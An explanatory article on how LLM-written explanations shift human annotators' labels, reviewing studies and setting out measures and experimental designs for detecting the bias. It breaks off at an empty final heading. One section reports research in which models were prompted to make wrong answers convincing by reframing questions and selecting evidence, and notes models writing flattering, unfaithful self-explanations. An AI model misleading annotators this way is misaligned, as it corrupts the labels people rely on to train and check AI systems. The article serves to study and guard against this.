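# Label bias from LLM-written explanations in annotation, and how to test for it

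## How model-written explanations enter labelling and why they can shift a label

Data labelling, or annotation, means assigning categories to items such as photographs, forum posts, factual claims or a chatbot's answers, either to train a computer program or to measure how well one performs. The people who do this are annotators (companies often call them raters), and the category an annotator picks is a label. Many projects now show annotators text from a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots. The text may be just a suggested label, or it may be an explanation, which gives reasons for or against a label, whether or not it names one. An explanation can correct an annotator's mistake, but it can also lead many annotators to the same wrong or one-sided answer. Label bias is a systematic shift of this kind, away from what the labels should measure.

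### From several answers to one label

A single annotator gets tired, misreads things and has opinions, so projects usually collect several answers per item and combine them, most simply by majority vote. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had five crowdworkers read each of 200 excerpts from New York conversations about COVID-19 and vaccination and tick the themes that applied. A theme counted if at least three of them ticked it. Voting like this removes errors that individual annotators make separately, but not an error that most of them share.

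Researchers usually check label quality by measuring inter-annotator agreement, which is how often annotators give the same label. Raw agreement can be misleadingly high when one label is much more common than the others. If 95 posts in 100 are harmless, two people who mark everything harmless without reading will agree perfectly. Researchers therefore prefer measures such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, which correct for the agreement expected by chance, so that 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Even with a kappa of 1, all the annotators could be wrong. Checking correctness requires a gold label from a stronger source than the crowd, such as expert adjudication or a documented fact. Schroeder and colleagues treat the unassisted majority vote as their ground truth, which is practical for a subjective task but means their experiment can show only that labels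 changed, not that they became less accurate.

Training on the finished labels adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs match those labels as often as possible. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional content moderation classifier isn't given the written safety policy, and instead infers it from what the posts labelled unsafe have in common and how they differ from the rest. If an explanation has nudged annotators into a stricter reading of the policy, nothing in the classifier's training labels shows that a laxer reading was intended.

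### Where the explanations appear

The simplest arrangement is review, in which a model proposes labels and a person approves or changes them. Schroeder and colleagues tested this with suggested labels but no explanations. In *ReasonScaffold*, Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava (2026) instead showed annotators an LLM's reasoning without its predicted label. The annotators first labelled conversational remarks for sentiment and for whether they contained an opinion. They then read the LLM's step-by-step reasoning about each remark and could revise their labels.

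Model-written explanations are nearly standard in content moderation. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe et al., 2026) surveys systems in which a model drafts a justification, tied to the platform's policy, for the human moderator who decides on a flagged post or an appeal. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, released in October 2025, take a policy and a post and return a conclusion and the reasoning behind it, which a developer can read.

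Raters in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) also had a model's help when judging whether sentences were factually correct. Depending on their group, they saw the model's verdict with evidence and reasoning, its verdict with a confidence level, the evidence alone, search results, or a debate.

The last setting is the comparison of two model answers. The rater chooses "A is better" or "B is better", and developers use thousands of these labels to train and grade chatbots. The rater may see a critique that lists the faults of each answer. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), the assistance was a decomposition, in which a model broke the comparison into smaller questions and answered them, and the rater combined the answers.

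### One comment, labelled twice

Kath and colleagues give the remark "He's one of those people" as an example of implicit hate speech. Suppose a platform forbids demeaning people for their ethnicity or religion, and five annotators see this comment with a few lines of the surrounding thread. One reads it as a sneer at a minority, and another as a complaint about people who recline their airplane seats. If two choose "hateful" and three choose "not hateful", the majority label is "not hateful", and the split correctly reflects that the wording doesn't settle whether the comment is hateful.

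Now suppose five similar annotators see the same comment with a model's explanation underneath. Kath and colleagues sketch one that identifies the phrase as a reference to a specific minority group, adds that it implies the group is undesirable, and concludes that the comment is hate speech. If four of the five annotators now choose "hateful", the label has flipped even though the comment has not changed.

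An explanation can change the majority label without having a dramatic effect on individual annotators. If each annotator, working alone, has a 30% chance of choosing "hateful", a majority of five will choose it about 16% of the time. If the explanation raises each person's chance to 60%, the majority will choose it about 68% of the time. (These figures, like the votes above, are invented for illustration.) The explanation's influence is the change in each annotator's probability of giving the model's label. Whether that influence is also bias depends on what the right label was, and this distinction needs to be defined before anyone collects data.

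### Routes by which the label can move

**Anchoring** is the tendency of a judgement to stay near the first answer a person has seen. An annotator who starts from the label "hate speech" asks whether there is good reason to change it, and it is easier to answer "no" to that than to the original question of whether the text is hate speech. The clearest evidence comes from suggestions given without reasons. When Schroeder and colleagues' annotators worked unassisted, their majority labels overlapped with GPT-4's suggestions 40% of the time. When annotators saw the suggestions, the overlap was 81–87%, depending on the display. One theme, people basing vaccine decisions on data, went from 4 occurrences to 19. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, raters also over-relied on the model's verdict when it came with only a confidence level. Showing them evidence without a verdict did no measurable harm on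 the sentences the model had got wrong.

An explanation can imply the model's label even when the verdict is hidden. Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava hide the verdict partly to avoid biasing annotators, but once an annotator has read that a phrase refers to a minority and marks its members as undesirable, only one label is left to choose.

**Selected evidence** can shift a label by directing the rater's attention. No explanation, whether written by a human or a model, lists everything relevant. *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2024) gives the example of explaining beef's effect on the climate by citing methane from cattle, which is acceptable but leaves out deforestation. In the comment, the model's reasoning directs the reader to the phrase "those people" and away from, say, an earlier message about airline seats. The same thing happened in a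 comparison in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. All three unassisted raters correctly chose answer A. One of the model's sub-questions was which answer offered more empathetic and detailed validation of the user's concern, with B already filled in, and all three assisted raters chose B. The choice of empathy as a criterion accounted for much of this shift, which didn't require any misstatement of fact.

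Selected evidence can also scatter people. For another item, whose answer was a film director, three raters each seized on a different fact that the model had filled in, and ended with three different wrong directors. A test that looks only for convergence on the model's answer would miss this. (These items came from a ranking by size of effect, with as few as three raters per group, so they illustrate mechanisms and give no idea of how common they are.)

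People who worry about LLM explanations usually worry that readers will take fluent, specific and calm text as a sign that the conclusion is sound. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that were mostly too hard for them, along with an AI answer that was wrong half the time. With the answer alone, participants accepted 60% of the right answers and 54% of the wrong ones. With an added explanation supporting the answer, they accepted 74% and 58%. Palod and colleagues conclude that such explanations raise acceptance regardless of correctness, which is a stronger claim than their data support. Each condition had 25 participants who judged four wrong answers each, so the rise from 54% to 58% amounts to about four judgements in a hundred, and acceptance rose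 more for right answers. The results do support a weaker claim, that the explanations made participants more likely to accept answers and gave them little help in rejecting wrong ones.

To **save effort**, an annotator paid per item may accept a complete, reasonable-looking answer without being persuaded by it. Timings are a rough way to look for this, and the results are mixed. Schroeder and colleagues' crowdworkers took longer with GPT-4's suggestions (66 to 79 seconds per excerpt, against 54 without), though an extra question about the quality of the suggestions accounts for some of the difference. They failed basic comprehension checks no more often, so they adopted the suggestions while still doing the task. In the empathy comparison, the assisted raters took between 57 and 347 seconds, against 27 to 80 for the unassisted ones, which suggests that they were at least reading and may have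 been convinced. On a yes-or-no item from the same source, two of the three assisted raters moved to the wrong answer. The two usable timings were 9 and 28 seconds, against 22 to 50 without help, and the 9-second timing suggests acceptance more than deliberation.

**Correction** is the legitimate route, and the one a project should want. For example, the thread above the comment may contain a complaint about immigrants that two annotators skimmed past. The explanation quotes the complaint, and the annotators find it in the thread and change their labels. The change alone doesn't distinguish correction from the other routes, because in all of them a label moves toward the model's answer after an annotator reads some text.

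The ReasonScaffold procedure is designed to correct labels. Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava told annotators to revise a label only if the reasoning revealed a cue they had overlooked or clarified a borderline case. Kappa rose from 0.76 to 0.98 for sentiment and from 0.73 to 0.85 for opinion, although annotators revised only about 1% of their labels. Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava interpret this as a few hard cases being resolved consistently. That may be right, but so few revisions could raise the sentiment kappa that much only if well over 90% of the remarks shared a single label. The study also had no gold labels, so its results can't show whether annotators noticed a real cue or gave way to the same argument.

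### Why a wrong label can come with a convincing explanation

An explanation's plausibility is easy to confuse with its faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing or close to how they would reason themselves, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the model's answer. Kunz and Kuhlmann cite a related distinction between descriptive explanations, which are meant to report how a system works, and persuasive ones, which are meant to build trust and understanding in the reader. An annotator tends to read an LLM's explanation as descriptive ("this is why the model chose hate speech"), even though its plausibility is all anyone can vouch for.

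An LLM can write a plausible explanation for nearly any answer. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write one argument for and one against the same answers to common-sense questions. One question asked where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The argument for "bedroom" was that a bedroom is private, and the argument against it was that people often share one. Neither argument adds any evidence about the person in question. On one of the two question sets, wrong answers averaged 2.81 on a five-point plausibility scale after a supporting argument and 1.85 after an opposing one. Right answers averaged 3.84 and 2.72, and they scored lower with a supporting argument than with none. Palta and colleagues suspect that arguing for an obvious answer makes people doubt it, but the ratings without arguments came from an earlier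 study, and a different set of annotators could explain part of the drop.

Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) named this problem in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, using "adversarial helpfulness" for explanations that make a wrong answer look right. For each of 500 common-sense questions, they picked a "second-best" answer that was wrong but not absurd. They also took 600 sentence pairs from an inference test, where the task is to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"), and used "neutral" as the wrong label throughout. Their prompt told the model to convince an audience that the wrong option was definitely correct and, for the common-sense questions, not to acknowledge that any other option was possible.

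Crowdworkers rated how convincing the wrong answers to common-sense questions were, before and after reading an explanation, by choosing 1, 3 or 5. The average rose from 2.96 to 3.53 with GPT-4's explanations, from 3.66 to 3.72 with Claude's and from 3.74 to 3.84 with GPT-3.5's. All three rises were statistically significant, but only the first is large enough to matter much. There is reason for caution about all three, because the ratings given before the explanation differed between models by almost 0.8 of a point, more than any of the rises, even though the wrong answers were the same and nothing on the screen yet differed by model. Also, nobody rated an answer twice without reading an explanation in between, so some of the rise could come from being asked again.

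Ajwani and colleagues also used three language models as judges. Two of them, Vicuna and WizardLM, rated the wrong answers as more convincing after the explanation, while the ratings from the third, Mixtral, did not change significantly. These results deserve little weight because the models' scores did not correlate with the human ones, and the published convincingness scores are identical whichever model wrote the explanation.

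The analysis of persuasion strategies has held up better over time. Ajwani and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to look for ten strategies in explanations written for wrong answers. It found reframing of the question in 92–95% of the explanations for the inference problems. In one example, the first sentence describes two boys in shorts throwing pebbles into water, and the second states that two boys are throwing pebbles into water. The first entails the second, but GPT-4 defended the label "neutral" on the grounds that the second sentence is accurate but leaves out details such as the boys' clothes. It had replaced the question of whether the second sentence follows from the first with the question of whether it is a complete summary. For the common-sense questions, the most frequent strategy was to emphasise the answer's advantages over its rivals (79–90%), followed by selective use of evidence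 and of facts (67–79%). Appeals to authority were rare. Some of this is due to the prompt, which asked for confidence and for an attack on the other options. The frequencies also can't be used to identify wrong answers, because the study had no comparison set of explanations for right ones. Ajwani and colleagues expected the same strategies to appear in both.

Kunz and Kuhlmann had three people examine GPT-4's responses to 200 ordinary instructions, which did not ask it to mislead. Of the 137 responses that contained an explanation, none was judged misleading by a majority of the three. This is somewhat reassuring, but a rater convinced by a bad explanation will not report it as misleading.

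Work from 2026 has shifted attention from deliberately wrong explanations to self-explanations, in which a model justifies its own answer, as is usual in labelling. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that self-explanations are faithful. A model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no access to a record of how it reached that answer. Asking for an explanation can itself change the answer. Models also tend to flatter and invent, which leads to coherent rationales that may have nothing to do with what caused the answer. Palod and colleagues illustrate the problem with ratings from participants, who judged how far each text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. Explanations that a second model had written afterwards, for an answer it had not produced, scored highest, at 83% of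 responses, compared with 56.5% for the first model's actual reasoning trace.

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that people evaluate a self-explanation as an argument instead of treating it as a report on the model. This seems right for annotators, and it makes the explanation's faithfulness to the model's reasoning somewhat less important. If the explanation of "He's one of those people" cites an earlier message about immigrants, the annotator can scroll up and check whether the message is there, however the model produced its label. The advice is harder to follow when the explanation rests on a claim the annotator cannot check, such as what the phrase means in an unfamiliar community.

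## Defining the bias before collecting labels

A project should decide what its labels are meant to record before anyone looks at them. Otherwise, the analyst can pick whichever standard makes a shift in the labels look best.

### Influence

Take one item and an explanation that favours some label, m. The explanation's influence on that item is

influence = P(label = m with assistance) − P(label = m without assistance)

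where P is the probability that an annotator from the pool gives the label. An influence of 0.30, or 30 percentage points, means that 30 more annotators in every 100 choose m. The figure can be negative if the explanation is bad enough to put people off. If the explanation doesn't state its label, someone has to record in advance which label it supports, or m will be open to argument later.

The formula compares two situations, but we can observe only one of them, because nobody can label the same item for the first time twice. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) write them as D(1), the decision a person would make on a case after seeing an AI recommendation, and D(0), the decision the same person would make without it. If we randomly choose which cases come with a recommendation, the two sets of cases are alike on average, so the difference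 between their average decisions estimates the recommendation's average influence.

In their own experiment, Ben-Michael and colleagues studied bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. For a random subset of cases, judges saw a recommendation, computed from a simple risk score, either to demand cash bail or to release the person without a deposit. Seeing the recommendation raised judges' agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points, from 69.9% to 75.5% of cases, but did not change their overall rate of misclassification, such as demanding bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble anyway.

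The 69.9% also shows that agreement with the model is a poor measure of influence, because judges would have agreed with most of the recommendations anyway. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines an "agreement fraction", the share of final decisions that match the system's, and a "switch fraction", the share of initial disagreements in which the person then adopts the system's answer. The switch fraction is closer to measuring influence, but it doesn't count people who move away from the model's answer, and it requires each person to give an answer before seeing the model's.

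### Gain and loss where gold labels exist

If every item has a gold label, the analyst can sort the items by whether the model's label is right. Let a be the share of items it gets right. On those items, the gain g is annotators' accuracy with assistance minus their accuracy without it. On the others, the loss h is their accuracy without assistance minus their accuracy with it. Writing r and w for unassisted accuracy on the items the model gets right and wrong,

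accuracy without assistance = a·r + (1 − a)·w

accuracy with assistance = a·(r + g) + (1 − a)·(w − h)

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

net change = a·g − (1 − a)·h

On the items the model gets right, m is the gold label, so g equals the influence. On the items it gets wrong, h also equals the influence if there are only two labels, because everyone who moves to m moves from the gold label. With three or more labels, h can be smaller than the influence, since some of the people who move to m were already wrong.

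Label bias is h here, and the net change in accuracy can hide it. Suppose the model is right on 80% of items (a = 0.8), and its assistance raises annotators' accuracy by 5 points on those items (g = 5) and lowers it by 15 points on the rest (h = 15). The net change is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 15, or one point. A project that reported only total accuracy would report a small improvement, even though annotators had become much less accurate on a fifth of the items. Setting the net change to zero gives the break-even point, a = h/(g + h), which is 75% in this example. If the model is right on fewer items than that, the assistance lowers total accuracy.

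A gain in total accuracy doesn't show that annotators have become better at judging the model's advice, either. If g and h are equal, the net change simplifies to (2a − 1)·g, which is positive whenever the model is right more than half the time. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered experiment in which 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations improved accuracy by making people follow the advice more often, whether or not it was correct. With a at 0.75, following both correct and incorrect advice 10 points more often raises accuracy by 5 points. Mishra and colleagues conclude that you can't tell from total accuracy whether people are following all advice more often or have become better at deciding when to follow it, which is a good reason to report g and h separately.

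The rate at which people follow the model is also not enough to identify bias. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. They score 100% if they override exactly the wrong answers, but 33.3% if they override only right ones.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. These terms are useful for describing an annotator's behaviour, but a count of accepted wrong answers overstates the assistance's effect, because some annotators would have made the same mistake unaided. Subtracting unassisted accuracy, as h does, removes those cases.

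### The Delaware news study

A University of Delaware experiment gives enough detail to calculate all of these quantities. For *The explanation makes sense*, Wang, Mahesh and colleagues (2026) recruited 124 crowdworkers in August 2024 to judge the political leaning of news articles. Each participant read three short extracts with headlines, all about the same story, from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing publisher, whose names were hidden. For each extract, they chose Left, Center or Right and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw the extract again with a label and explanation from the 2024 model GPT-4o, and answered a second time. Half the participants got brief explanations of about 25 words, and half got detailed ones of about 54 words. This produced 372 pairs of judgements on 60 articles.

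GPT's label counted as right if it matched the publisher's rating on AllSides, a website that classifies news outlets by their politics. By this standard, GPT was right in 184 of the 372 cases, so a was 49.5%.

Participants agreed with GPT's label 61.3% of the time before they saw it and 71.8% afterwards, an influence of 10.5 points. Some of that increase might have come from rereading the extract, since no group reread it without GPT's help. Participants' accuracy rose from 68% to 76% where GPT was right and fell from 26% to 18% where it was wrong, leaving overall accuracy unchanged at 47%.

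Wang and colleagues also counted the decisions that changed. Of the 51 changes, 19 corrected an incorrect judgement, 19 made a correct judgement incorrect, and 13 replaced one incorrect label with another, so the total number of correct judgements did not change. The table breaks these changes down by explanation length, with gains and losses calculated from the counts.

| | Brief | Detailed | Both |
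|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of judgements | 186 | 186 | 372 |
| Decisions changed | 14 (7.5%) | 37 (19.9%) | 51 (13.7%) |
| Became correct: GPT right / GPT wrong | 4 / 1 | 12 / 2 | 16 / 3 |
| Became incorrect: GPT right / GPT wrong | 0 / 5 | 1 / 13 | 1 / 18 |
| Gain g where GPT was right | 4 of 87 (4.6 points) | 11 of 97 (11.3 points) | 15 of 184 (8.2 points) |
| Loss h where GPT was wrong | 4 of 99 (4.0 points) | 11 of 89 (12.4 points) | 15 of 188 (8.0 points) |
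| Net change in accuracy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the whole study, the formula gives 0.495 × 8.2 − 0.505 × 8.0, which is zero after rounding. The exact counts are 15 judgements gained and 15 lost.

The study's comparison of the two formats is its most useful part for anyone designing a test. Detailed explanations changed more than twice as many decisions as brief ones and had about three times the loss, but total accuracy didn't change in either group. Someone measuring only total accuracy would have concluded that neither format had an effect.

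Participants' errors also became more like GPT's, although accuracy did not fall. Participants made 199 incorrect judgements before seeing GPT's output and 199 after, but the number that matched GPT's own incorrect label rose from 103 (52%) to 127 (64%).

The results give little evidence that the explanations helped participants work out when GPT was right. Participants corrected 16 of the 59 judgements (27%) that they initially got wrong and GPT got right, but abandoned 18 of the 48 (38%) that they initially got right and GPT got wrong. These counts are too small to establish that participants were easier to mislead than to correct, but they are no evidence of the reverse. Participants' average confidence rose from 5.29 to 5.75, and by almost the same amount whether GPT was right (0.46) or wrong (0.45), so a project can't use annotators' growing confidence as evidence that an explanation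 has corrected them.

The net change of zero shouldn't be read as a general property of such explanations, because it depends on which articles the researchers picked. GPT was right on 49% of the cases in the experiment but on only about 42% of the larger collection of extracts from which they came. With the same gain and loss, the net change across that collection would have been −1.2 points, and with a model that was right 80% of the time it would have been about +5. (This is only a rough projection, since a better model's mistakes might be harder to spot, which would increase h.)

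### When no single answer is correct

Some questions, such as whether a remark is offensive or an article is slanted, may have several defensible answers, and then there is no gold label from which to calculate g and h. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats a label as a measurement, like an answer in a survey. In its simpler model, each item has one true label, and an annotator's answer differs from it because the item is hard, because the annotator has a lasting tendency such as strictness, or because of momentary causes such as tiredness. In the extended model, each annotator also has their own true reading of the item, which differs from the shared reading by a stable personal amount.

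Neither model has a term for assistance, but one is easy to add. It would represent a push toward m that affects everyone who reads the same explanation. Because these readers are all pushed the same way, the effect doesn't average out over more labels, as the effect of tiredness does.

Whether a study assumes one correct label per item or allows several can change where the errors seem to come from. Chew and colleagues analysed 500 sentence pairs that four annotators had labelled for whether the first sentence entails the second. The annotators had also written reasons for their labels and, two months later, judged whether each label and reason made sense, without knowing whose they were. When Chew and colleagues defined an error as a departure from the consensus, error rates varied mostly between items (a variance of 0.55, against 0.09 between annotators). When they defined it as a label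 that its own author later rejected, almost all the variation was between annotators (1.41, against 0.00 between items). Four annotators are too few to trust these exact figures, but the reversal is large.

Chew and colleagues therefore suggest examining which annotators accept whose labels. If rejections cluster on items that everyone finds hard, a single gold label is a reasonable target. If particular annotators or pairs of annotators consistently disagree, the disagreement is part of what the project should measure. Chew and colleagues expect most tasks to show both patterns, so a project may need gold labels for some items and a different target for the rest.

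For items without a single answer, the target can be the label distribution that a stated population would produce when labelling unassisted. The population has to be named because the available annotators may not resemble it. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, use a standard correction from opinion polling and weight each group by its share of the population divided by its share of the annotators. In their simulation, the population is half type A, who seldom find posts offensive, and half type B, who often do, but each post has labels from six As and three Bs. The weights are 0.5 ÷ 0.667 = 0.75 for an A and 0.5 ÷ 0.333 = 1.5 for a B, so each B counts twice as much as each A. If 30% of As and 60% of Bs call a post offensive, the raw labels give a rate of 40% and the weighted labels give 45%, which is correct for this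 population.

Weighting helps only if the chosen characteristics are related to how people label. The Delaware participants included 68 Democrats and 21 Republicans, so if the target had been the views of American news readers, party would have been an obvious characteristic to check.

The remaining step is to measure how far assistance moves the distribution. A common choice is total variation distance. For each label, take the difference between its assisted and unassisted shares, ignore the sign, add up the differences and halve the sum:

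distance = ½ × (sum over all labels of |share with assistance − share without|)

Suppose annotators working alone rate an article 30% Left, 50% Center and 20% Right, and annotators who see an explanation rate it 45%, 35% and 20%. The distance between the two distributions is ½ × (15 + 15 + 0) = 15 percentage points, meaning that at least 15% of annotators would have to change their label to turn one distribution into the other. Researchers usually calculate this distance for each item and average the results, as *Structured Credal Learning* (2026) does when comparing pairs of annotators. Some leave out the halving, which doubles the distance. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), a competition in predicting how annotators disagree, used this "Manhattan" distance to score yes-or-no judgements.

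Total variation ignores the order of the labels, so the distance would still be 15 points if the explanation had moved 15% of annotators from Right to Left instead of from Center to Left. For ratings on a scale, Leonardelli and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies the share of labels moved by the number of steps they move. It is 0.15 for the shift from Center to Left and 0.30 for the shift from Right to Left.

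Neither distance has a direction, so a large value could mean that annotators moved toward the explanation's label, away from it, or apart from one another. Reporting influence alongside the distance shows which of these happened. Both distances are also above zero by chance. If a population divides evenly between two labels, two unassisted groups of five annotators will differ by about 25 points on an average item. It therefore makes sense to compare the assisted-to-unassisted distance with the distance between two unassisted groups of the same size.

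Calculating one distribution for a whole dataset reduces this noise, but it can also hide the effect. In the Delaware study, the published accuracy figures imply that participants' first answers were about 25% Left, 51% Center and 24% Right, and their final answers 23%, 51% and 26%. The distance between these distributions is roughly 2 points, even though agreement with GPT rose by 10.5 points. GPT's labels moved answers to the left on some articles and to the right on others, and these shifts nearly cancelled out. When suggestions all push the same way, the effect still shows in the pooled distribution. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, the theme of basing vaccine decisions on data rose by 7.5 points, which took it from the least common of three personal motives for vaccination to joint second.

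Even an item-by-item comparison can miss a bias, because an explanation could change which annotators choose which label while leaving every item's split intact. A similar gap appears in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber et al., 2026), which compared language models' survey answers with those of real populations. Models trained on text from a demographic group came closer to that group's answers on individual questions, but models only told to play a member of the group did slightly better at reproducing how answers to different questions go together. A project that intends to study groups of annotators should compare the distributions within each group too.

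The Delaware study shows how much depends on the target, because it used the publisher's rating as the correct label. Every *New York Times* article counted as Left, whatever the extract contained. Wang and colleagues defend this by citing an earlier project that checked about 34,000 articles and found that the article's leaning matched the publisher's nearly 97% of the time. But those were full articles averaging 968 words, while the study's participants saw extracts averaging 77. Several participants complained that they couldn't judge bias from so little text.

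In the 188 cases where GPT's label differed from the publisher's, participants working alone chose the publisher's label 26% of the time, less often than if they had guessed at random among the three labels. They chose GPT's label 55% of the time, probably because many of these extracts didn't read like their publisher's usual politics. If the labels were meant to identify the leaning of outlets, GPT's explanations lowered accuracy on these cases by 8 points. If they were meant to record how readers perceive the extracts, that loss doesn't matter, and the relevant result is that the explanations raised the share choosing GPT's label from 55% to 68%, a shift of about 13 points toward a reading that most participants already held.

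## Choosing which conditions to compare

Studies often compare "explained" with "unexplained" labelling, but the unexplained group may see either the item alone or the item with the model's label and no reasons. Comparing against the item alone measures the combined effect of the label and the reasons, while comparing against the item with a label measures only what the reasons add. These results can differ a lot, so readers can learn little from a finding like "explanations raised agreement with the model by 10 points" unless they know what the unexplained group saw.

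The studies described so far use different baselines. Schroeder and colleagues compared bare labels with no help, while Palod and colleagues compared an answer plus an explanation with the answer alone. In the Delaware news study, Wang and colleagues compared participants' answers before and after they read a label with an explanation. No group saw only the label "Left" or "Right", so the study doesn't show how much the label alone would have changed participants' answers.

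Sometimes the baseline is another explanation. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes work by Martens and colleagues, who used an LLM to turn SHAP scores, which measure how much each input contributed to a prediction, into short stories. General users found the stories more convincing than the raw scores in 93% of cases and understood the model better, but they agreed with it no more often. This is evidence that convincing text doesn't always change decisions. The comparison can't show the effect of having an explanation at all, because everyone saw one.

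### The two-by-two design

The standard way to separate the effect of a label from the effect of an explanation is to vary them independently, which gives four groups. The percentages below are invented and show the share of annotators who choose the same label as the model.

| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **No suggested label** | Unassisted: 30% | Explanation-only: 50% |
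| **With suggested label** | Label-only: 46% | Label plus explanation: 56% |

Each pair of groups answers a different question:

| Comparison | Difference | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Label-only minus unassisted | 16 points | The effect of a bare label |
| Explanation-only minus unassisted | 20 points | The effect of the reasons, including any label that readers infer from them |
| Label plus explanation minus label-only | 10 points | What the reasons add when the label is already visible |
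| Label plus explanation minus explanation-only | 6 points | What naming the label adds to the reasons |
| Label plus explanation minus unassisted | 26 points | The effect of the whole package |

For the same annotators, a researcher would correctly report 26 points when comparing the full package with unassisted labelling, but 10 points when comparing it with a bare label.

Analysts usually summarise a table like this with two main effects and an interaction. The main effect of the explanation is its average effect over the two label settings, and the main effect of the label is its average over the two explanation settings:

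main effect of explanation = ½ × [(50 − 30) + (56 − 46)] = ½ × (20 + 10) = 15 points

main effect of label = ½ × [(46 − 30) + (56 − 50)] = ½ × (16 + 6) = 11 points

The interaction is the amount by which the explanation's effect changes when the label is also present:

interaction = (56 − 46) − (50 − 30) = 10 − 20 = −10 points

Main effects are more precise than a comparison of two groups because they use data from all four, but they can mislead someone choosing a procedure. In a project that always shows labels, adding explanations would increase influence by 10 points. The 15-point main effect applies to a project that shows labels to half its annotators, and probably no project does that.

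If the label and the explanation worked independently, the group that saw both would be at 30 + 16 + 20 = 66%. It is at 56%, so the interaction is −10. A negative interaction most likely means that the explanation already reveals the label, so stating the label tells annotators little. Alternatively, the same suggestible annotators may respond to either kind of help, so adding the second sways no one new. A positive interaction would mean that the explanation makes people trust a label they would otherwise have ignored.

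The comparisons work only if nothing else differs between the groups. The model's label for an item must be the same in all four, and the explanation-only text should be the full explanation with its verdict sentence deleted. If the model wrote a new explanation without a verdict, its reasons would be different, and the 6-point difference would then mix the effect of naming the label with the effect of changing the argument. Where gold labels exist, the analyst should also fill in one table for the items the model got right and another for those it got wrong, to separate gains from losses.

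A project that can't run four groups should normally drop the explanation-only group, unless it plans to hide the model's labels in practice. The remaining three groups still show the effect of the label and explanation together, and how much of that effect the label alone would produce.

### Recommendations with and without reasons at MIT Solve

*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports a field experiment that used those three groups at MIT Solve, a programme that connects social entrepreneurs with funding. The participants were 72 experts (MIT Solve staff, reviewers and affiliates) and 156 community screeners, mostly business students. They screened 48 proposals and decided whether each should pass to the next round. The proposals were drawn at random from the 531 submitted to a 2024 competition on health equity.

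MIT Solve screens applications against five criteria. Its staff regard three as objective: whether the project has at least a prototype, whether it addresses the competition's question and whether it uses technology. They regard the other two as subjective: whether the application is complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it is good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. Depending on the condition, screeners saw no recommendation, GPT-4's pass-or-fail recommendation on each criterion, or the recommendation with a rationale of around 200 words. Each screener worked under two of the three conditions, and together they made about 3,000 decisions.

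GPT-4 recommended passing 42% of the proposals, while screeners who saw no recommendations passed 68%. GPT-4 was stricter partly because the researchers had set its threshold to match the organisers' aim of rejecting more than half. Seeing its recommendations made screeners 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal, averaged over the two AI conditions. The increase was 6.5 points with recommendations alone and 11.5 points with rationales as well, a statistically significant difference.

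The 9-point figure understates GPT-4's influence because its recommendations to pass pushed decisions the other way. The next table, calculated from the published estimates, shows the share of decisions that matched GPT-4's recommendation, whether or not the screener could see it.

| GPT-4's recommendation | No recommendation visible | Recommendation only | Recommendation with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
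| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on an objective criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Fail on a subjective criterion | 24% | 44% | 56% |

The rationale made a reliable difference only in the bottom row, where it raised agreement by a further 12 points. Experts responded much like the community screeners, so knowledge of the field gave little protection.

Lane and colleagues conclude that a fluent rationale sways people more on matters of opinion than on matters of fact. This is plausible, since a screener can look up whether a prototype exists but not whether a proposal deserves a reviewer's time. But the difference could also arise because the rationale had less room to raise agreement on the objective criteria. There, the bare recommendation had already brought agreement to 82%, while on the subjective criteria more than half the screeners still disagreed. The researchers also couldn't randomise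 which proposals GPT-4 rejected on which grounds, so the results for each criterion come from different proposals. A fairer test would add rationales to subjective and objective items with similar label-only agreement.

Mouse-tracking data give some support to the idea that screeners rely on rationales instead of checking for themselves. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on a subjective criterion without giving reasons, screeners who clicked around more were more likely to reject it, perhaps because they had looked for a problem and found one. Screeners who were given a rationale did not show this pattern. But screeners chose how much to click, so other differences between careful and hurried people could explain the result.

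In this design, screeners in every condition, including the one without recommendations, could open a tab with an AI-written summary of the proposal. This is worth changing in any study that copies the design, because the baseline isn't strictly unassisted labelling, and the experiment couldn't detect whether the summaries made proposals sound better than they were. The comparisons between conditions are still fair, because everyone had the same tab.

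### Did the rationales improve decisions?

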